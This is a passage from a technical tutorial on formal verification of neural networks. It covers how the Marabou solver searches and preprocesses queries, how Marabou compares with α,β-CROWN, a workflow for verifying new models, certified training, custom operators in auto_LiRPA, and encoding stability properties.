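Marabou also adds an auxiliary variable a = h − z for each ReLU, with a ≥ 0. The neuron is off if h = 0 and on if a = 0, so the solver can split on it by lowering the upper bound of h or a to zero. Earlier versions added equations during the search, which meant rebuilding the whole table of equations. Wu and colleagues report that avoiding this cut the running time of Marabou's linear solver by more than half.

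### How the search works

Marabou first looks for values that satisfy the linear constraints, including the straight lines that enclose each ReLU, and ignores the ReLU constraints themselves. It uses the simplex method, a standard algorithm that adjusts variables until every equation and bound holds, or proves that this is impossible. One solution here is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, with z₁ = z₂ = 1, h₁ = h₂ = 1.25 and y = 2.5. These values violate both ReLU constraints, because ReLU(1) is 1, not 1.25.

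The first version of Marabou used the Reluplex method, which repairs one violated ReLU at a time. Suppose it lowers h₁ to 1. Then y falls to 2.25, and the simplex method has to raise h₂ to 1.5 to bring y back to 2.5. Repairing h₂ pushes h₁ back up, so the repairs cycle. After repairing the same ReLU repeatedly, the solver splits on it.

By default, Marabou 2.0 instead uses a procedure called DeepSoI (SoI is short for "sum of infeasibilities"). It adds up the violations of all the ReLU constraints and tries to reduce the total to zero. The violation of one ReLU is the smaller of h and a, which is 0.25 for each neuron in the solution above. DeepSoI guesses which neurons are on or off, which makes the total a linear function, and then minimises that function. It then changes some of the guesses at random and tries again.

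| Guess | Total violation | Smallest value |
|---|---|---|
| Both on | y − 2x₁ | 0.5 |
| First on, second off | y − x₁ − x₂ | 0.5 |
| First off, second on | y − x₁ + x₂ | 0.5 |
| Both off | y | 2.5 |

The total never reaches zero, so no counterexample exists. If the query required only y ≥ 1.9, the total for the first guess would reach zero at x₁ = 1 and y = 2, and Marabou would return a counterexample.

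With hundreds of neurons the solver can't try every guess, so a total that stays positive does not by itself prove that no solution exists. Marabou then splits on the constraint with the largest estimated effect on the total. In the example, suppose it splits on the first neuron. If that neuron is off, h₁ is 0 and y is at most 2, which contradicts y ≥ 2.5. If it is on, the linear part still has a solution, at x₁ = x₂ = 1 with h₂ = 0.5, so Marabou also splits on the second neuron. Then y equals x₁ + x₂ if the second neuron is off and 2x₁ if it is on, and neither can exceed 2. All three cases end in a contradiction, so the verdict is UNSAT.

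This is the same tree that neuron splitting gave in α,β-CROWN. The tools differ mainly in how they close a leaf. α,β-CROWN needs a tight enough bound, while Marabou needs a contradiction between linear constraints.

### Preprocessing

Marabou would probably never start this search, because its preprocessor can settle the example first. The preprocessor passes bounds back and forth through all the constraints, including the one on the output:

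| Round | New bounds | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | h₁ and h₂ are at least 0.5 | Their sum is at least 2.5 and neither exceeds 2 |
| 2 | Both neurons are on, so h₁ = z₁ and h₂ = z₂ | Their outputs are positive |
| 3 | x₂ is between −0.5 and 0.5 | x₁ is at most 1, and z₁ and z₂ are at least 0.5 |
| 4 | z₁ and z₂ are at most 1.5 | x₁ is at most 1 |
| 5 | h₁ and h₂ are at least 1 | Their sum is at least 2.5 |
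| 6 | x₂ = 0, so z₁ and z₂ are at most 1 | Rounds 3 and 4 again, with the tighter bounds |
| 7 | y is at most 2 | Contradiction |

Plain CROWN could prove only y ≤ 3 because it works from the inputs and never uses the assumption that y is at least 2.5. Clip-and-Verify later gave α,β-CROWN a similar ability to use the output condition.

Even an incomplete pass helps. For the query y ≥ 2.001, the table would need about two thousand rounds to reach a contradiction, but the first two rounds show that both neurons are on, and the simplex method can then finish the proof without any splits.

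Marabou 1.0 had this pass too, but it could take much of the running time. A better data structure in 2.0 made the pass about 60 times faster. The preprocessor also merges variables that must be equal and removes constants.

### The parts around the search

Marabou's network-level reasoner computes bounds layer by layer. It runs every time the search reaches a new state and passes any tighter bounds back to the solver. Users can choose among seven methods. The default, DeepPoly, is essentially CROWN with fixed slopes and no optimisation of α and β. Two others are interval and symbolic propagation, and the remaining four need Gurobi, a commercial solver, to solve linear or mixed-integer programs.

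Marabou infers the layers from the constraints, even hand-written ones, so the user doesn't have to describe them. If it fails to find a layered structure, it does not start the reasoner, and the search runs without these bounds. This is worth checking when a hand-written query is unexpectedly slow.

Gurobi can also replace Marabou's own simplex solver within DeepSoI. With the `--milp` option, Marabou preprocesses the query, tightens the bounds and then sends a mixed-integer program to Gurobi, which runs the whole search. Neither approach is always faster, so it makes sense to try both on a few queries.

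Splitting can't make sigmoid and tanh exact, so Marabou offers abstraction refinement for them. It replaces the function with linear bounds and solves the query. If the solution doesn't match the real function, it adds constraints that exclude the solution and solves again. Suppose a solution has z = 1 and h = 0.80, although sigmoid(1) is about 0.73. For positive z the sigmoid curve lies below its tangents, so the solver can add

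h ≤ 0.73 + 0.20(z − 1) whenever z ≥ 0

with the numbers rounded up slightly. This excludes the false solution but no real one. The refinement can continue for a long time if a property holds only narrowly.

How completely Marabou can treat a query depends on the functions in it:

| Constraint | Complete search | Refinement | Proof certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, leaky ReLU, maximum, absolute value, sign, "or" | yes | not needed | yes |
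| Rounding, clipping | yes | not needed | no |
| Sigmoid, tanh | no | yes | no |
| Softmax, product of two variables | no | no | no |

For the functions in the last row, Marabou has only bounds and relaxations. It may prove a property with these, but if they are too loose, it cannot make the relaxations exact.

### Running Marabou

The command `pip install maraboupy` installs the Python interface on Linux and macOS. This program checks the two-neuron query, using the ONNX file exported earlier:

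```
from maraboupy import Marabou
net = Marabou.read_onnx("tiny.onnx")
X = net.inputVars[0].flatten()
Y = net.outputVars[0].flatten()
for x in X:
    net.setLowerBound(x, -1.0)
    net.setUpperBound(x, 1.0)
net.setLowerBound(Y[0], 2.5)
options = Marabou.createOptions(numWorkers=4,
                                timeoutInSeconds=60)
result, values, stats = net.solve(options=options)
print(result)
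```

As in a VNN-LIB file, the bound on the output describes a counterexample, so `unsat` means that y never reaches 2.5.

The command line is simpler if the query is already in a VNN-LIB file:

```
./Marabou tiny.onnx tiny.vnnlib --num-workers=4
```

Python is the better choice for queries that a program generates, or for constraints that the file format can't express.

The most important choice is how to use several processor cores. With `--num-workers` alone, every worker solves the whole query with a different random seed, and the first to finish gives the answer. Marabou's README recommends this for fewer than about 30 threads. It works well when a counterexample exists, because only one worker has to find it. If the property holds, one worker still has to complete a whole proof, so extra workers help only to the extent that some seeds lead to shorter proofs than others.

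The `--snc` flag turns on split-and-conquer, which divides the query among the workers. By default, it splits the input ranges if the network has at most ten inputs and splits the piecewise-linear constraints otherwise. The README's example for one of the ACAS Xu networks sets `--initial-divides` and `--num-online-divides` to 4, `--initial-timeout` to 5 seconds and `--timeout-factor` to 1.5.

Marabou first makes 2⁴ = 16 subqueries and gives each one 5 seconds. It divides any that time out into another 16 and gives those 7.5 seconds each, then 11.25 seconds at the next level. If every subquery timed out at the first two levels, there would be 4,096 at the third. A short initial timeout produces many small subqueries, while a long one makes workers spend more time on subqueries that need splitting. The initial timeout doesn't limit the total running time, so users need to set a separate overall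 timeout.

The default bound-tightening method is a sensible start. Tightening by linear programming gives better bounds but solves up to two linear programs per neuron, or up to 600 for an ACAS Xu network, so it saves time overall only if the better bounds shorten the search enough. The README recommends building Marabou with Gurobi for the best speed. This requires compiling from source with `-DENABLE_GUROBI=ON` and obtaining a licence, which is free for academics.

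The `--branch` option changes the splitting rule. Isac lists `relu-violation`, `polarity` and `babsr` among the choices. `relu-violation` favours ReLUs that the search has often found violated, and `polarity` favours neurons whose bounds are nearly symmetric around zero, so that both halves of the split make progress. `babsr` is the BaBSR rule, which α,β-CROWN also uses. `--prove-unsat` makes Marabou write a proof certificate, but it does not work with split-and-conquer, so users may have to give up parallel speed to get one.

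### How much faster is version 2.0?

Wu and colleagues compared Marabou 2.0 with an early version on 745 queries from four applications: loops in robot navigation, the effect of haze on a traffic-sign classifier, activation patterns in ACAS Xu networks, and formal explanations of a digit classifier. Each run had one processor core, 8 gigabytes of memory and an hour of processor time. Neither version used Gurobi.

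Version 2.0 was at least twice as fast as the early version on 428 queries (57 per cent) and at least ten times as fast on 263 (35 per cent). Median peak memory fell from 604 to 57 megabytes. For one robot controller, the early version timed out on all five queries, while version 2.0 proved all five in 6 to 14 minutes.

The new version was slower on some queries. One robot query with a counterexample took 0.4 seconds in the early version and 35.8 in the new one, and another went from 0.2 to 25.5 seconds. A few such slowdowns are not surprising, because finding a counterexample depends partly on luck. The comparison covers only queries that both versions support, from applications where researchers had already used Marabou. It is good evidence that the tool improved, but it doesn't compare Marabou with other verifiers.

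### Marabou or α,β-CROWN?

For large networks, α,β-CROWN is the better choice. In the 2023 competition it solved 721 queries to Marabou's 594, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Marabou clearly trails verifiers that use GPUs, especially on larger networks. Marabou can load large networks, and its team entered it in image benchmarks such as VGGNet16 and TinyImageNet, but it processes far fewer subproblems at a time. In 2024 the team planned to add GPU support, but Isac's 2026 tutorial does not list it as an option.

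Hardware matters more now than it did in 2024. That year, the tools in second to fifth place ran on a machine with 64 processor cores and no graphics processor (GPU), which cost the same to rent as the GPU machines. In 2026, the top eight tools all chose a GPU machine. The three tools that ran without a GPU included a deliberately simple baseline and a program that only searches for counterexamples, so hardware does not fully explain the difference in ranking. Still, a user with a good graphics card has little reason to start with Marabou on a standard robustness query.

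Marabou is most useful when the property is unusual. Users can add a linear constraint between any variables in the query, including hidden neurons. To check whether y stays below x₁ + 1.5 in the example, VNN-LIB 1.0 users added a layer to the network, but in Marabou one line is enough:

```
net.addConstraint(Var(Y[0]) - Var(X[0]) >= 1.5)
```

(`Var` belongs to the newer layer of the Python interface, which allows constraints in ordinary notation.)

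To search for driving loops in the robot study, the researchers put k copies of the controller into one query, one for each time step. They added constraints for how each action changes the robot's state and required the last state to equal the first. Marabou treated the whole chain as one network and computed bounds through it. It found loops in some cases where gradient-based attacks had found none, and researchers later observed loops of this kind on a real robot.

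In another study, researchers used Marabou to verify Decima, a network that schedules jobs on a computing cluster. The property to prove was that users can't get their jobs scheduled earlier by misstating the resources they need. Decima is a graph neural network, which is hard to express in ONNX, so the researchers wrote it directly as constraints. Marabou proved the property for most of the job profiles they examined and found violations for some. Researchers have also used the interface for networks that compute with integers, writing the rounding and clipping steps by hand because PyTorch could not export them to standard ONNX.

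This advantage has shrunk since 2024 because α,β-CROWN supports VNN-LIB 2.0, which can express many of these properties. α,β-CROWN also handles sines and cosines, which are missing from Marabou's list of constraints, so it is the more natural choice for a controller combined with a nonlinear physical model.

| | Marabou | α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| Main hardware | Processor cores | Graphics processor |
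| Best suited to | Small and medium networks | Small to very large networks |
| Complete search | Piecewise-linear functions | ReLU networks; it can also split other functions, without becoming exact |
| Unusual properties | Arbitrary linear constraints and "or" between any variables | VNN-LIB 2.0, or changes to the computation graph |
| Proof certificates | Yes, for some functions and settings | Not among the features its team describes |
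| Gurobi | Optional, but faster | Needed for certain benchmarks |

A user who needs a certificate for a ReLU network should therefore look at Marabou first. For a small network without one of these special requirements, running both tools is reasonable. Their methods differ enough that one may settle a query on which the other times out, and conflicting answers would reveal a bug or an encoding mistake.

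### Competition record and maintenance

*The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) ranked Marabou second of seven tools, ahead of every other tool that ran without a graphics processor. *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2024) ranked it third of eight, behind α,β-CROWN and PyRAT. Both reports list the same code version for Marabou, so the team apparently entered the same program both years.

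That version had a soundness problem. The α,β-CROWN team found that Marabou could report no counterexample on a vision transformer benchmark where one was expected. For these networks, Marabou passed the problem to Gurobi, which wrongly returned "infeasible". Marabou's team was still investigating when the 2024 report appeared, and did not enter that benchmark again. An UNSAT result from Gurobi therefore needs particular care when the network contains softmax or products.

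Marabou was not among the seven ranked tools in 2025 or the 13 that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026, so its earlier rankings are a poor guide to how it would rank today.

The project is still active in other ways. Isac taught tutorials on Marabou in July and September 2026, the second of which is listed in the proceedings of FMCAD, a conference on formal methods for computer-aided design. Davis and colleagues built their 2026 branching method into both Marabou and α,β-CROWN. Marabou is also the only verifier listed as supported in *Verifier Backends*, part of the documentation for Vehicle. Vehicle is a language that lets engineers state properties in the terms of their own problem, such as distances and angles, and translates them for the verifier.

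Marabou's online manual is outdated, according to Isac's slides. The *Installation* page still offers Windows builds and support for Python 2.7, although the project no longer supports Windows, according to the README. New users will do better to start with the tutorial's examples and note the exact code version they install. The README's sample query, property 3 on an ACAS Xu network, is a good first test because the property was already proved with Reluplex in 2017, so the answer should be UNSAT.

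## How does one verify a new model or extend a verifier?

Both tools come with working examples, but a new model has no query files, tested configuration or known answer, so an error could come from almost anywhere. Working in small steps helps because each step checks something the next one relies on.

### From a trained model to a full batch

Users should pin the software versions first, because a verifier may fail or behave differently with the wrong version of its bounding library. *abCROWN*, a page in the documentation of the certified training library CTRAIN, specifies the exact α,β-CROWN commit that CTRAIN includes and requires the matching version of the bounding library auto_LiRPA. Outdated instructions are a common problem. *β-CROWN*, the code page for Wang, Zhang and colleagues' 2021 paper, lists Python 3.7 and PyTorch 1.8 as requirements and directs users to the newer repository,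 while auto_LiRPA now needs at least Python 3.11 and PyTorch 2.0. Users who want to compare several verifiers can install and manage them in Miniconda environments with Auto-Verify, but its developers have tested it only on Linux.

This step also includes checking licences. The open-source index Ecosyste.ms lists auto_LiRPA under the permissive BSD-3 licence. A Gurobi licence that works on a laptop may not cover a cluster.

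Next comes the export to ONNX. Calling `net.eval()` beforehand matters, because dropout and batch normalisation compute something different during training. The exported file then has to agree with the original model:

```
import numpy as np, onnxruntime as ort
net.eval()
session = ort.InferenceSession("tiny.onnx")
name = session.get_inputs()[0].name
for _ in range(1000):
    x = torch.rand(1, 2) * 2 - 1
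    a = net(x).detach().numpy()
    b = session.run(None, {name: x.numpy()})[0]
    assert np.allclose(a, b, atol=1e-5)
```

If the model's code contains an `if` that depends on the input, the exporter may record only the branch that its sample input took. The test inputs should therefore cover the whole input set, including its corners.

The third step is a projected gradient descent (PGD) attack, because a counterexample makes further work on that query unnecessary. PGD starts at random points, moves each one in the direction that increases the violation, and moves any point that leaves the input set back to its edge. Take the two-neuron network and the false claim that y stays below 1.9. At (0.3, 0.1) both neurons are on, so y = 2x₁ and only x₁ changes. With steps of 0.25, x₁ goes to 0.55, then 0.8, then 1.05, which PGD moves back to 1. There y is 2, which violates the claim. A start at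 (−0.5, 0.2) fails, because both neurons are off and the gradient is zero. Attacks use many restarts because a single random start would fail this way a quarter of the time, since both neurons are off in a quarter of the square.

If the attack finds nothing, bound propagation alone shows how far the query is from a proof. It helps to try several sizes of input set, not only the intended one. This code, adapted from auto_LiRPA's *Quick Start*, does so for the example:

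```
from auto_LiRPA import (BoundedModule, BoundedTensor,
                        PerturbationLpNorm)
centre = torch.zeros(1, 2)
bounded = BoundedModule(net, centre)
for eps in [0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 1.0]:
    box = PerturbationLpNorm(norm=np.inf, eps=eps)
    x = BoundedTensor(centre, box)
    lower, upper = bounded.compute_bounds(
        x=(x,), method="backward")
    print(eps, upper.item())
```

The upper bounds should be 3ε, which gives 0.75, 1.5, 2.25 and 3, while the true maximum is 2ε. CROWN therefore proves y < 2.5 without splitting up to ε = 0.83, close to the intended size of 1. If a model fails even at a hundredth of the intended size, the cause is more likely an encoding mistake or very loose bounds, and a longer search will not fix either.

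The complete search is worth running only after that, and at first on perhaps ten instances, some with bounds close to zero and some with bounds far from it. At a limit of 600 seconds each, 10,000 test images could take 69 days. A small sample shows whether most instances finish in seconds or reach the limit, and it can also be used to tune the settings. The full batch should save each result as it arrives, together with the configuration and random seed, so that a crash doesn't erase days of results.

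### When it fails

| Symptom | Usual cause | First remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unsupported operator | The exporter used an operation that the tool lacks | Rewrite it with supported operations and compare the outputs again |
| Out of memory before any split | Large matrices for the hidden neurons' bounds | Share α, or use a cheaper propagation method |
| Out of memory during splitting | Too many subproblems at once | Halve the batch size |
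| Bounds that never improve | Splits that miss the source of the looseness, or a real counterexample | Attack again inside the worst subproblem, then change the kind of split |
| Timeout on every instance | A region or model that is too hard | Divide ε by ten and see whether anything finishes |
| "Unknown" after a few seconds | A crash that a script recorded as a result | Read the error output |
| A verdict that contradicts a known input | An encoding mistake, or a bug in the verifier | Follow the input through each stage |

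The last and most serious failure is when the tool returns UNSAT but the user has an input that breaks the property. The user can first check whether that input, after normalisation, lies inside the limits in the property file, then whether the ONNX file gives it the same output as the original model, and finally whether that output satisfies the property file's output assertion. If all three hold, the user can shrink the input set to that single point and run the tool again. If the tool still returns UNSAT and the point violates the property by a clear margin, that is strong evidence of a bug, and the small query makes a good bug report.

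If every instance still times out at a tenth of the intended size, better settings will rarely be enough. The user then has to either verify a weaker property or use a different model.

### Why the model often has to change

Ordinary training optimizes a network for correct outputs but does nothing to keep its bounds tight. Adversarial training, which trains on inputs found by attacks, doesn't solve the problem. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, writes that verifiers fail to certify adversarially trained networks in a reasonable time, despite years of progress. β-CROWN's results on MNIST show that this claim is too strong for the smallest networks, but it fits the CIFAR-10 networks better.

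Certified training puts the bounds into the training objective. For a two-class classifier, let the margin m be the correct class's score minus the other class's score. The usual training loss is ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is small when m is large. Suppose that m is 3 for one image, that an attack finds a perturbed version with m = 1, and that interval bound propagation (IBP) guarantees only m ≥ −2. These margins give losses of 0.05, 0.31 and 2.13, and the true worst-case loss lies between the last two. Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbed image (0.31), while IBP training lowers the loss at the guaranteed margin (2.13), which it can do only by raising that margin.

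This pressure also tends to reduce the number of unstable neurons. If the inputs of a layer can each vary by r in either direction, its outputs can vary by |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. A neuron is unstable if its value at the centre of the region is closer to zero than this distance. For z₁ = x₁ + x₂ and ε = 0.1, the distance is 0.2, and halving both weights halves it. Training can therefore make a neuron stable by shrinking its weights or by moving its centre value away from zero. Consistent with this, *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) includes a penalty on the absolute size of the weights, which had helped in earlier work.

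One would expect tighter bounds to make better training objectives, but the loosest ones have worked best. De Palma attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity, which suit gradient-based training. Pure IBP training has a price, however. It needs a long schedule that raises ε gradually, and it makes the network much less accurate on ordinary images. Later methods therefore mix intervals with attacks:

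| Method | What it uses during training |
|---|---|
| IBP | Intervals over the whole region |
| CROWN-IBP | Intervals for hidden neurons and CROWN for the output, with a gradual change to plain IBP |
| SABR | Intervals over a smaller box, around a point that an attack has found |
| TAPS | Intervals for the first part of the network, an attack for the rest |
| MTL-IBP | A weighted average of the attack loss and the interval loss |

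In the example, MTL-IBP with a weight of 0.1 on the interval loss gives 0.9 × 0.31 + 0.1 × 2.13 = 0.49. TAPS responds to the finding, repeated in *CTBENCH* (2024), that the error of interval bounds grows exponentially with depth. SABR's small box doesn't cover the whole region, so its loss is not a sound bound. That is acceptable because a complete verifier checks the finished network.

### What verifiability costs

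Papers on certified training report both clean accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly, and certified accuracy, the share for which a verifier also proves robustness. Certified accuracy cannot exceed clean accuracy, and it depends on the verifier and its time limit as well as on the network.

Raising certified accuracy usually lowers clean accuracy, and vice versa, which makes methods hard to compare. If one method reaches 80 per cent clean and 60 per cent certified accuracy and another reaches 75 and 63, neither is better on both measures. Most earlier papers reported a single such pair, often without saying how they had chosen it. Kaulen and colleagues instead tuned each method automatically over the whole range of trade-offs, using a fast incomplete verifier to guide the search. They found that many published configurations were poorly tuned and that recent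 progress was smaller than the original papers had claimed, especially for larger perturbations. SABR generally did best where clean accuracy was high, and MTL-IBP where strong guarantees mattered more. A user should therefore first decide how much clean accuracy the application can lose, then tune for that point.

De Palma tries to recover some of the lost accuracy by using an adversarially trained network of the same architecture as a teacher. The new network is trained with a certified loss plus a term that pulls its last hidden layer towards the teacher's. The resulting networks had better trade-offs than those trained by the same methods without a teacher, and far higher certified robustness than the teacher. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes a simpler version that compares only the output scores. However, De Palma writes that the best certifiably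 robust models still have worse trade-offs than adversarially trained ones.

Outside image classification, Li and colleagues used α,β-CROWN's bounds to train a controller for a two-dimensional quadrotor. Their method divides the set of states into boxes, penalises every box whose lower bound is negative, and splits the boxes where training makes no progress. The resulting controller was five times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples alone. This is only one case, but a benefit is plausible because the training objective is almost the same as the property being verified.

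Some queries remain hard even after certified training. In the 2026 competition's benchmark "Challenging Certified Training", Ladner and colleagues list at least 17 instances without a verdict. Only one tool proved instances 14 and 15, after 481 and 298 seconds.

### What CTRAIN automates

For image classifiers, CTRAIN covers most of the procedure. It implements certified training methods, including *taps*. After training, it exports the network to ONNX, writes a VNN-LIB file for each image, runs α,β-CROWN and saves the results as JSON. It can split a batch into chunks and resume an interrupted run. It also clips the input bounds to the valid pixel range, so a pixel of 0.99 with ε = 0.02 has an upper bound of 1 instead of 1.01.

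Some details of its code can mislead a user who looks only at the results:

- One function runs the verifier in a separate process, so that a crash doesn't stop the whole batch. It reports the crash as "unknown", the same as an inconclusive run.
- For an unknown result, the function that calls the verifier multiplies the time by ten. With the default limit of 600 seconds, an average may therefore contain values of 6,000. This is useful for automatic tuning but wrong as a measurement.
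- The function that writes the property files takes two values of ε, one for the file name and comment and one for the actual limits. If they differ, the name is no guide to the query.
- The files put a redundant `and` around each alternative, which the VNN-LIB 2.0 grammar does not allow.

### Adding an operator to auto_LiRPA

If a model contains an operation that the library doesn't support, the easiest solution is to build it from supported ones. Li and colleagues list these, which include exponentials, logarithms, square roots, trigonometric functions, maxima and softmax. Softplus, a smooth alternative to ReLU defined as s(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), is not on their list, but it can be built from the exponential and logarithm.

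Composing softplus from the exponential and the logarithm works but loosens the bounds. For z between −2 and 2, the upper line for the exponential is 1.81z + 3.76. Adding 1 and taking the tangent to the logarithm at the middle of its input range gives s(z) ≤ 0.38z + 1.56. At z = 0 this bound is 0.87 too high, while a line fitted directly to softplus is 0.43 too high, exactly half as much. The composed version also overflows for large inputs, because e⁸⁹ is too big for a 32-bit floating-point number.

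A new operator needs a forward rule, an interval rule and a pair of lines. The forward rule is the function itself. Softplus always increases, so the interval rule only has to evaluate it at both ends of the input interval, which gives 0.127 to 2.127 in the example. TorchLean, a library for the proof assistant Lean, uses the same rule for sigmoid and tanh.

The lines need a proof that they enclose the function. The slope of softplus is the sigmoid σ(z), and its second derivative σ(z)(1 − σ(z)) is always positive, so the curve bends upwards everywhere. Two standard facts about such curves complete the proof:

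- The straight line between two points of the curve lies above it. Any z between l and u equals (1 − t)l + tu for some t from 0 to 1, and therefore s(z) ≤ (1 − t)s(l) + t·s(u).
- Every tangent lies below the curve, so s(z) ≥ s(m) + σ(m)(z − m) for any m.

With m in the middle of the range, the lines are 0.5z + 1.127 above and 0.5z + 0.693 below. In code:

```
def softplus_lines(l, u):
    s = torch.nn.functional.softplus
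    gap = u - l
    k_up = torch.where(gap > 1e-4, (s(u) - s(l)) / gap, 0.0)
    b_up = s(u) - k_up * u
    m = (l + u) / 2
    k_low = torch.sigmoid(m)
    b_low = s(m) - k_low * m
    return k_low, b_low, k_up, b_up
```

Such code easily becomes unsound when l and u are very close. A programmer might avoid dividing by zero by replacing small gaps with 10⁻⁴, which makes the slope too low. If the code also drew the line from the left end, starting at s(l), the line would pass below s(u) at the right end. The version above draws the line from the right end and sets the slope to zero for small gaps, which gives the constant s(u). This is a valid upper bound because softplus never decreases. A good way to catch such mistakes is to pick l, u and a point between them at random, and check that softplus at that point lies between the two lines. These tests can't replace the proof, which holds only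 for exact arithmetic.

auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators* describes how to connect such rules to the library:

1. Wrap the computation in a PyTorch `Function` with a `symbolic` method, which gives the operator a name in the exported graph. It also needs a gradient if attacks or training are to work.
2. Call the function in the model through `.apply()`.
3. Write a Bound class that contains the rules. The existing classes in the folder `auto_LiRPA/operators` are the best templates.
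4. Pass the name and the class to the library:

```
BoundedModule(model, sample,
              custom_ops={"MySoftplus": BoundMySoftplus})
```

A user can test the new class by bounding a network with a single softplus and comparing the result with the lines above. Input splitting should then work without further changes because it only needs valid bounds on smaller boxes, but splitting on the new operator takes more work.

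### The same change in Marabou

In Marabou, the first thing to check is whether the function is piecewise linear. If so, the user can often write it with existing constraints and leave the solver alone. Clipping a value to the range from −1 to 1, for example, is the same as

ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z − 1) − 1

Marabou has a built-in clipping constraint, but it can't produce proof certificates for that constraint. Encoding clipping with two ReLUs avoids this limitation but adds a neuron to split on.

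A smooth function such as softplus is harder because a complete search cannot reduce it to linear cases. One option is to divide the range of the input z into segments and use an "or" constraint to require that z lie in one segment and the output h lie between a tangent and a chord for that segment. An UNSAT verdict then also holds for the real function, because these bounds allow every value that softplus can take. A SAT verdict may come from a value of h that softplus never produces, so the user has to run the counterexample through the real network.

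Adding a proper new constraint type requires changing the C++ source. The parser has to recognise the operator, the preprocessor and the network-level reasoner need rules for its bounds, and the search needs a way to split or refine it. To support proof certificates, the developer must also justify each new deduction in a form that the proof checker accepts. This is much more work than writing one Bound class, so a user who only needs a proof should try the enclosure first.

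### From a stability condition to a computation graph

Sometimes the verifier supports every operator in the model, but the property is hard to express. In the tutorial by Li and colleagues, for example, the textbook conditions for stability aren't in a form that α,β-CROWN accepts.

Take a system whose state x becomes g(x) = x² at the next step. It settles at 0 if it starts with |x| < 1 and grows without limit if it starts with |x| > 1. The starting points from which a system settles form its region of attraction, and we want to prove that some set lies inside this region. Suppose the Lyapunov function is V(x) = x² and the verifier searches the box from −2 to 2. Requiring V to fall everywhere in the box fails, because the state 1.5 moves to 2.25, where V is larger. The set {x : V(x) < ρ} works for a suitable ρ, but with several state variables such a set is usually not a box, and the verifier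 accepts only boxes.

Li and colleagues therefore turn the condition into an either-or statement about the whole box. For every x in it, one of the following must hold:

- V(x) ≥ ρ, so x lies outside the set and doesn't matter
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) is still in the box

This is enough for a proof. A state inside the set must satisfy the second line, so its V falls by at least the fraction κ and the next state is also inside the set. With κ = 0.19, each step multiplies V by at most 0.81, so V approaches zero.

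The computation graph returns all the quantities in the condition as one tensor, as the interface requires, and keeps the batch dimension:

```
class Stability(torch.nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        g = x * x
        V, V_next = x * x, g * g
        return torch.cat((V_next - 0.81 * V, V, g), dim=1)
```

In a real application, `g` would contain a neural controller and a model of the physical system, and `V` would often be a network as well.

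To check the condition, the tool rewrites it so that "and" is on the outside. For example, "(A and B) or C" becomes "(A or C) and (B or C)". It then proves each part separately. For each part, a small box counts as proved once one of its alternatives holds throughout the box.

The difficulty of the proof depends on ρ. V falls fast enough for |x| ≤ 0.9, so with ρ = 0.8 the two alternatives overlap only between 0.894 and 0.9, and the verifier has to place a split inside that strip. With ρ = 0.6 the overlap starts at 0.775 and the proof is much easier, but it covers fewer starting points. With ρ = 1.2 the claim is false, and x = 1.05 is a counterexample.

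The interface accepts only strict inequalities for outputs, but the first output is exactly 0 at x = 0, so one of the tutorial's examples requires that output to be less than 10⁻⁶. This weakens the result slightly, because V is certain to fall only where 0.19x² is at least 10⁻⁶, which means for |x| above about 0.0023. The proof therefore shows that the state gets within about 0.0023 of zero, but not that it converges to zero.

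For continuous-time systems, the condition applies to the rate at which V changes, ∇V(x)·f(x), where f gives the direction of motion, because there is no next step. If the user writes `JacobianOP` in the graph, auto_LiRPA adds the gradient calculation and bounds it. The user must also exclude a small region around the resting point and prove that the motion points inwards wherever the set touches the edge of the box. Users who have scripts of such conditions for dReal, an older solver for nonlinear constraints, can run them on α,β-CROWN by changing the import line.

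### Skills and learning resources

Running a standard robustness query requires familiarity with PyTorch and the command line, and may involve troubleshooting graphics drivers. Adding an operator requires enough calculus to prove that two lines enclose a curve, and changing Marabou requires C++. In applications like the control example, the hardest part is usually knowing the field well enough to write down the right property, and no verifier can check whether that property is the right one.

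A good first exercise is the script `simple_verification.py` from auto_LiRPA's *Examples*, which bounds the outputs of a small image classifier in several ways. To work with complete tools, readers can use the notebooks from a half-day lab at the AAAI conference in January 2026, linked from VNN-COMP's *International Verification of Neural Networks Competition*. The notebooks work in a browser and cover running verifiers on benchmarks and preparing a new benchmark. The control tutorial includes complete code for its examples.

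For the theory, Aws Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* starts from the basics. *Safety and Trust in Artificial Intelligence with Abstract Interpretation*, by Singh, Laurel and colleagues including Huan Zhang of the α,β-CROWN team, treats bound propagation as part of a general method for analysing programs.

### The MATLAB interface

Engineers who already work in MATLAB can skip part of this. Since release R2026a, a support package from MathWorks runs α,β-CROWN on ONNX and PyTorch models. One function exports a MATLAB network, and another takes the file, the input limits and the correct label:

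```
result = verifyNetworkRobustness(modelfile, XLower, ...
    XUpper, label, numClasses, Algorithm=options)
```

The settings are ordinary MATLAB options, so the user doesn't write a VNN-LIB file or a configuration file. Using a graphics card requires a Parallel Computing Toolbox licence, and the package runs on the processor if it finds no suitable card.

The call suits properties of the form "the network always predicts this class". It doesn't directly fit Property 1 of ACAS Xu, which limits a single score to 1,500.

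Users of the interface still have to choose the settings and prepare the data. With the ACAS Xu configuration, for example, they have to rescale the inputs, so a distance of 1,500 feet becomes (1,500 − 19,791) / 60,261 = −0.304. If a user rescaled the network but left the inputs in feet and radians, the call would still run, but it would verify a region far from the intended one.

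## How does VNN-COMP work, and what do its scores tell a user?

VNN-COMP runs many verifiers on the same queries and on machines of equal cost, so its results are a good place to start when choosing a tool. However, experts tune the tools for benchmarks they already know, so a user with a new model and default settings may see a different ranking.

### The rules

The competition grew out of a 2019 workshop and has taken place every year since 2020. Under the 2025 rules, as Kaulen and colleagues describe them, each team supplies an install script, a prepare script and a run script. The install script also has to obtain any licences the tool needs. The run script receives a network file, a property file and a time limit. The organisers run all the tools themselves on Amazon's cloud, where each team picks one of three machines that cost the same to rent:

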